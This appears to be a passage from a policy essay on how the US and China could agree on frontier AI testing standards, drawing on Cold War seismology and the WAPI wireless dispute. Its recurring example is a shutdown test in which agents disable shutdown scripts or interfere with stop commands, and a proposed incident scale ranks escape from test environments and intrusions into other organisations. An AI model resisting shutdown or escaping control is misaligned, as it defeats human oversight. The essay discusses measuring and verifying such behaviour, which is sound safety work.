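| Subject | What both sides gain by coordinating | Where the temptation to cheat comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | They can read each other's documents | Rarely, unless a definition decides which models a restriction covers |
| Incident scales | They know how serious an alert is | Each would like to hear of the other's incidents and hide its own |
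| Test protocols | They can compare results | Each may test its own models less thoroughly if bad results carry a penalty |
| Risk thresholds | They can use the same warning level | If crossing the threshold means stopping, each gains by continuing |

Rival states should therefore find it easiest to agree on terms and hardest to agree on thresholds. They might still agree on a threshold that only requires a company to notify its own government, because the company's rivals gain little when it complies.

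Some precautions fit neither game because a country benefits from them whatever its rival does. For example, an agent that disables its shutdown script endangers its own developer before it endangers anyone abroad. Sheehan's parallel approach works best for these precautions, and shared tests would reduce the work they require by letting each country learn from the other's mistakes. A safeguard that delays a release by a week might be worth adopting whatever the rival does, but a six-month pause almost certainly wouldn't be.

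### How seismologists prepared for a nuclear test ban

Cold War seismology is the best precedent for rival states agreeing on how to measure something before they decide what to do about it. To ban underground nuclear tests, governments needed a way to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Experts from East and West met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed within two months on a detection system with about 170 land stations.

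The agreement soon broke down. Data from new American underground tests suggested that explosions would be harder to identify with the system than the experts had estimated. The Soviet Union refused to reopen the findings, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. The group's mandate excluded judging whether the system would be good enough to verify a nuclear test ban treaty. An American and a Soviet seismologist could therefore agree on a data format without either government conceding that it could accept a ban.

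The group also ran a trial in 1984 in which 37 countries exchanged basic measurements of seismic events. In a second large trial, in 1991, countries also exchanged the recordings themselves. A third began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty's seismic network and international data centre grew out of the group's work.

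The group's narrow task helped it succeed, as did having many of the same people work on it for years. It also helped that the data were useful for studying earthquakes even if no treaty followed. Seismometer recordings reveal little about how to build a bomb, so countries could share them at modest risk to their security.

But the group's work couldn't produce a treaty by itself. The treaty was signed twenty years after the group was created, and negotiations began only after the Cold War had ended. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and it still isn't in force. Still, the group had a tested system ready when governments wanted one, which probably saved the negotiators years.

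The comparison with AI is weakest on detection. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government responsible cooperates. A model in a closed data centre gives off no such signal, so foreign testers need either access from the developer or published weights. Seismologists could also spend two decades on a method because explosions didn't change much in that time, whereas an AI test can go out of date before a committee has finished commenting on it.

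The rehearsals would transfer better to AI. The joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resemble the 1984 trial, because their participants mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong when different laboratories run the same test. But the network doesn't include China, whereas the seismologists' group included both superpowers.

### How a wireless standard became a trade dispute

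In 2003 China adopted WAPI, a mandatory security standard for wireless networks. It had a good technical reason to want a new standard, because researchers had already broken the security method then built into Wi-Fi. But the Chinese authorities kept WAPI's encryption algorithm secret and gave it only to selected Chinese companies. A foreign chipmaker would have had to work with one of those companies, and perhaps reveal its designs to a competitor.

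Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect. In March 2004 three senior members of the US administration, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to the Chinese government to object. China postponed the requirement indefinitely the following month.

The dispute then moved to the joint committee of ISO and IEC that later created SC 42. China proposed WAPI as an international standard, competing with 802.11i, a security upgrade from the US-based engineering association IEEE. Some Chinese delegates couldn't get American visas for a meeting in Florida in late 2004. In February 2005 the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt. In 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China appealed, accusing IEEE of misconduct, but lost. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI.

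This should have been a coordination game, since everyone wanted laptops and phones to connect. The committee succeeded in giving most of the world a secure common standard. But it failed to persuade China that the choice was purely technical, because the winner stood to gain sales, licence fees and influence over encryption. In the coordination table, China gets a payoff of 2 from using the American protocol and 1 from staying apart. If the drawbacks of accepting a rival's technology reduce that 2 to 1, China no longer has a reason to join.

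WAPI also shows how secrecy can ruin a standard that has technical merit. The nearest parallel in frontier AI would be a test whose questions only one country can see. Asia Society notes that the American executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The government has good reason to keep it secret, because the thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do. But a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust a bad score on that benchmark, just as Intel had little reason to trust WAPI's secret algorithm.

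### Secrets, export controls and empty agreements

Even an open exchange can give away too much. A terrorist can learn which knowledge matters from a list of questions that separates dangerous biology models from harmless ones. Test results can also show a rival where a country is ahead or behind. Some American supporters of talks openly value this kind of insight. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US diplomat Jeannette Chu warned against losing the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read that would have reason to send less candid experts.

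Experts from rival states can reduce the risks of cooperation by choosing the subject carefully. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A shutdown test is a good candidate because its scenarios can involve ordinary office work. For biology tests, rival states could agree on how to recruit volunteers and report results while each kept its own questions secret.

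Asia Society would put nuclear, biological and similar weapons risks early on the agenda, since neither the American nor the Chinese government wants such knowledge to spread. It considers cyberattacks more sensitive because of reported Chinese hacking of American critical infrastructure and American concern about Chinese theft of intellectual property. But the American agencies with the most relevant experience work in secret. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. Its staff could probably share advice on organising a test, but very little about the test itself.

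Export controls add a legal obstacle. Companies generally need a licence to send even fairly ordinary American technology to an organisation on the US Entity List. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a plausible partner for testing, has been on the list since 2025. After the US government added Huawei in 2019, some American engineers were unsure whether they could still discuss technical details in committees where Huawei took part.

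The Commerce Department responded in 2020 with an exemption for standards work involving Huawei, and in 2022 it extended the exemption to the whole Entity List. Companies can share certain technology and software without a licence to develop, adopt or apply a voluntary standard if they intend the standard to be public. The exemption covers some encryption technology and items under the lightest controls. The controls generally do not apply to information that is already public.

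A method for counting shutdown failures would therefore probably qualify for the exemption. Advanced chips wouldn't, nor would technology that the United States controls to prevent the spread of biological weapons. The exemption also wouldn't protect two laboratories that privately exchanged controlled software without working on a standard. Formal standards work therefore gives American companies legal protection that an informal exchange doesn't, though their lawyers would still want to check what each expert planned to share.

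The WAPI dispute shows that governments can also politicise a committee. SC 42 has mostly avoided this, and its members started a Chinese-led project that names weapons of mass destruction as an AI risk. But that document will contain only guidance. If a regulator could use it to block a model, governments would take much more interest in who edited it. A committee should therefore finish as much of the method as it can before anyone attaches penalties to the result, as the seismologists did.

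Another danger is that rivals will agree only on words vague enough to suit both. Laboratories can check for this. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each run the agreed shutdown test 1,000 times on the same model. If one counts 10 failures and the other 80, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the text leaves something important unspecified. The experts can then find out whether differences in the prompts, the tools or the definition of interference caused the gap. A text that passes this check may still be weak, but it is specific enough for the two laboratories to get similar results.

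SC 42 may also lack people with the expertise to write such a test. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) overstates the problem when it treats most of the committee's members as lacking deep AI expertise, since national bodies can nominate outside specialists.

 

Developers already help to some extent. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's contributions to standards and early drafting work. But more experts wouldn't fill every gap, because some of the methods don't exist yet. MIRI judges that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, found that OpenAI specified measurement methods and thresholds in far less detail than the rest of the blueprint.

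### Which countries and agencies would do the work

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write frontier standards. It rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
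|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and its allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the examples weaken the claim that rivals should begin with tests. The paper assigns testing standards to the allies, because they have similar values and attitudes to risk, and process standards to the United States and China. This reasoning makes sense for thresholds but is less convincing for test methods, since two countries can count shutdown failures in the same way and still disagree about how many are acceptable.

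The paper also suggests that the allies could later submit their standards to SC 42. That would save time, but China would receive a nearly finished text from its rivals, much as foreign chipmakers did with WAPI. Chinese experts would be more likely to accept a test if they had helped choose its scenarios.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 21 September 2026, the day after American and Chinese officials discussed AI incidents in New York. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asks the United States to lead work on international standards for frontier models. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the standards would cover how much AI research a company has automated, when people must review that research, and how to classify and report incidents. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to put them into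 law.

Common severity levels for incidents are the most promising area for agreement between rival states. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had a seven-level scale for nuclear events since 1990, and an AI scale could work similarly. Interference with a stop command inside a simulation might be level 1, an escape from the test environment level 2, and a break-in at another organisation level 3. An American laboratory that saw three shutdown failures in 1,000 simulated runs would record a level 1 incident, and rival governments could agree to alert each other only at level 3 or above. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the standards to cover incidents both in testing and after release.

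The scale could be tested on many real cases. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists recent incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two governments start by sharing limited information about such incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding technical subgroups and consultations after an incident.

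A scale wouldn't force either country to report honestly, however. A more basic problem is that OpenAI's plan would build on safety institutes in ten countries, and China isn't one of them. The work would run through the American testing centre, whose mandate includes promoting US dominance of AI standards. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as an invitation to adopt a rival's rules. OpenAI also has a stake in the scale, which would determine how serious its own incidents looked.

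OpenAI has more ambitious goals that a severity scale can't meet. Two weeks earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both ideas face the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that stopped could lose to one that continued.

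Asia Society is more concerned with who would carry out an agreement. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are not the officials who can give orders. It blames the collapse of the Geneva channel mainly on its reliance on diplomats and White House generalists, whereas Brookings counted the American delegation there in 2024 as technical experts. Both organisations conclude that future delegations need technical knowledge and political authority.

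A standard could partly narrow this gap. Scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the American testing centre could work on a common text without needing permission to negotiate a treaty. But neither institution could require a developer to provide its best model or make a government act on a bad result. Asia Society expects a process lasting at least one to two years, with technical channels, political supervision and a few narrow agreements to build confidence. It also observes that American officials have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, which they could change without creating a new institution.

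Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to study how the two countries could check each other's statements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, "our model accepts shutdown" is too vague to check, but a developer could state that a particular version of its model interfered with shutdown in fewer than 5 of 1,000 runs under a named protocol. A standards committee could supply the protocol and define interference.

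Shih and colleagues discuss three ways to check such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the shutdown test, an inspector might watch the runs, a cryptographic proof might show that the tested model is the one customers use, and equipment in the data centre might record what ran there. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes similar software and hardware methods, and warns that developers' reports don't replace outside checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a fairly optimistic assessment that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Shih and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

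The two countries could start with a claim they can check without any of this technology. A laboratory in each could download the same open-weight model, run the same shutdown test and publish the number of failures. Neither would need access to a closed model or have to trust the other's choice of version. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. As with the seismologists' trials, both governments would learn whether the method worked before either had to decide how many failures to allow.
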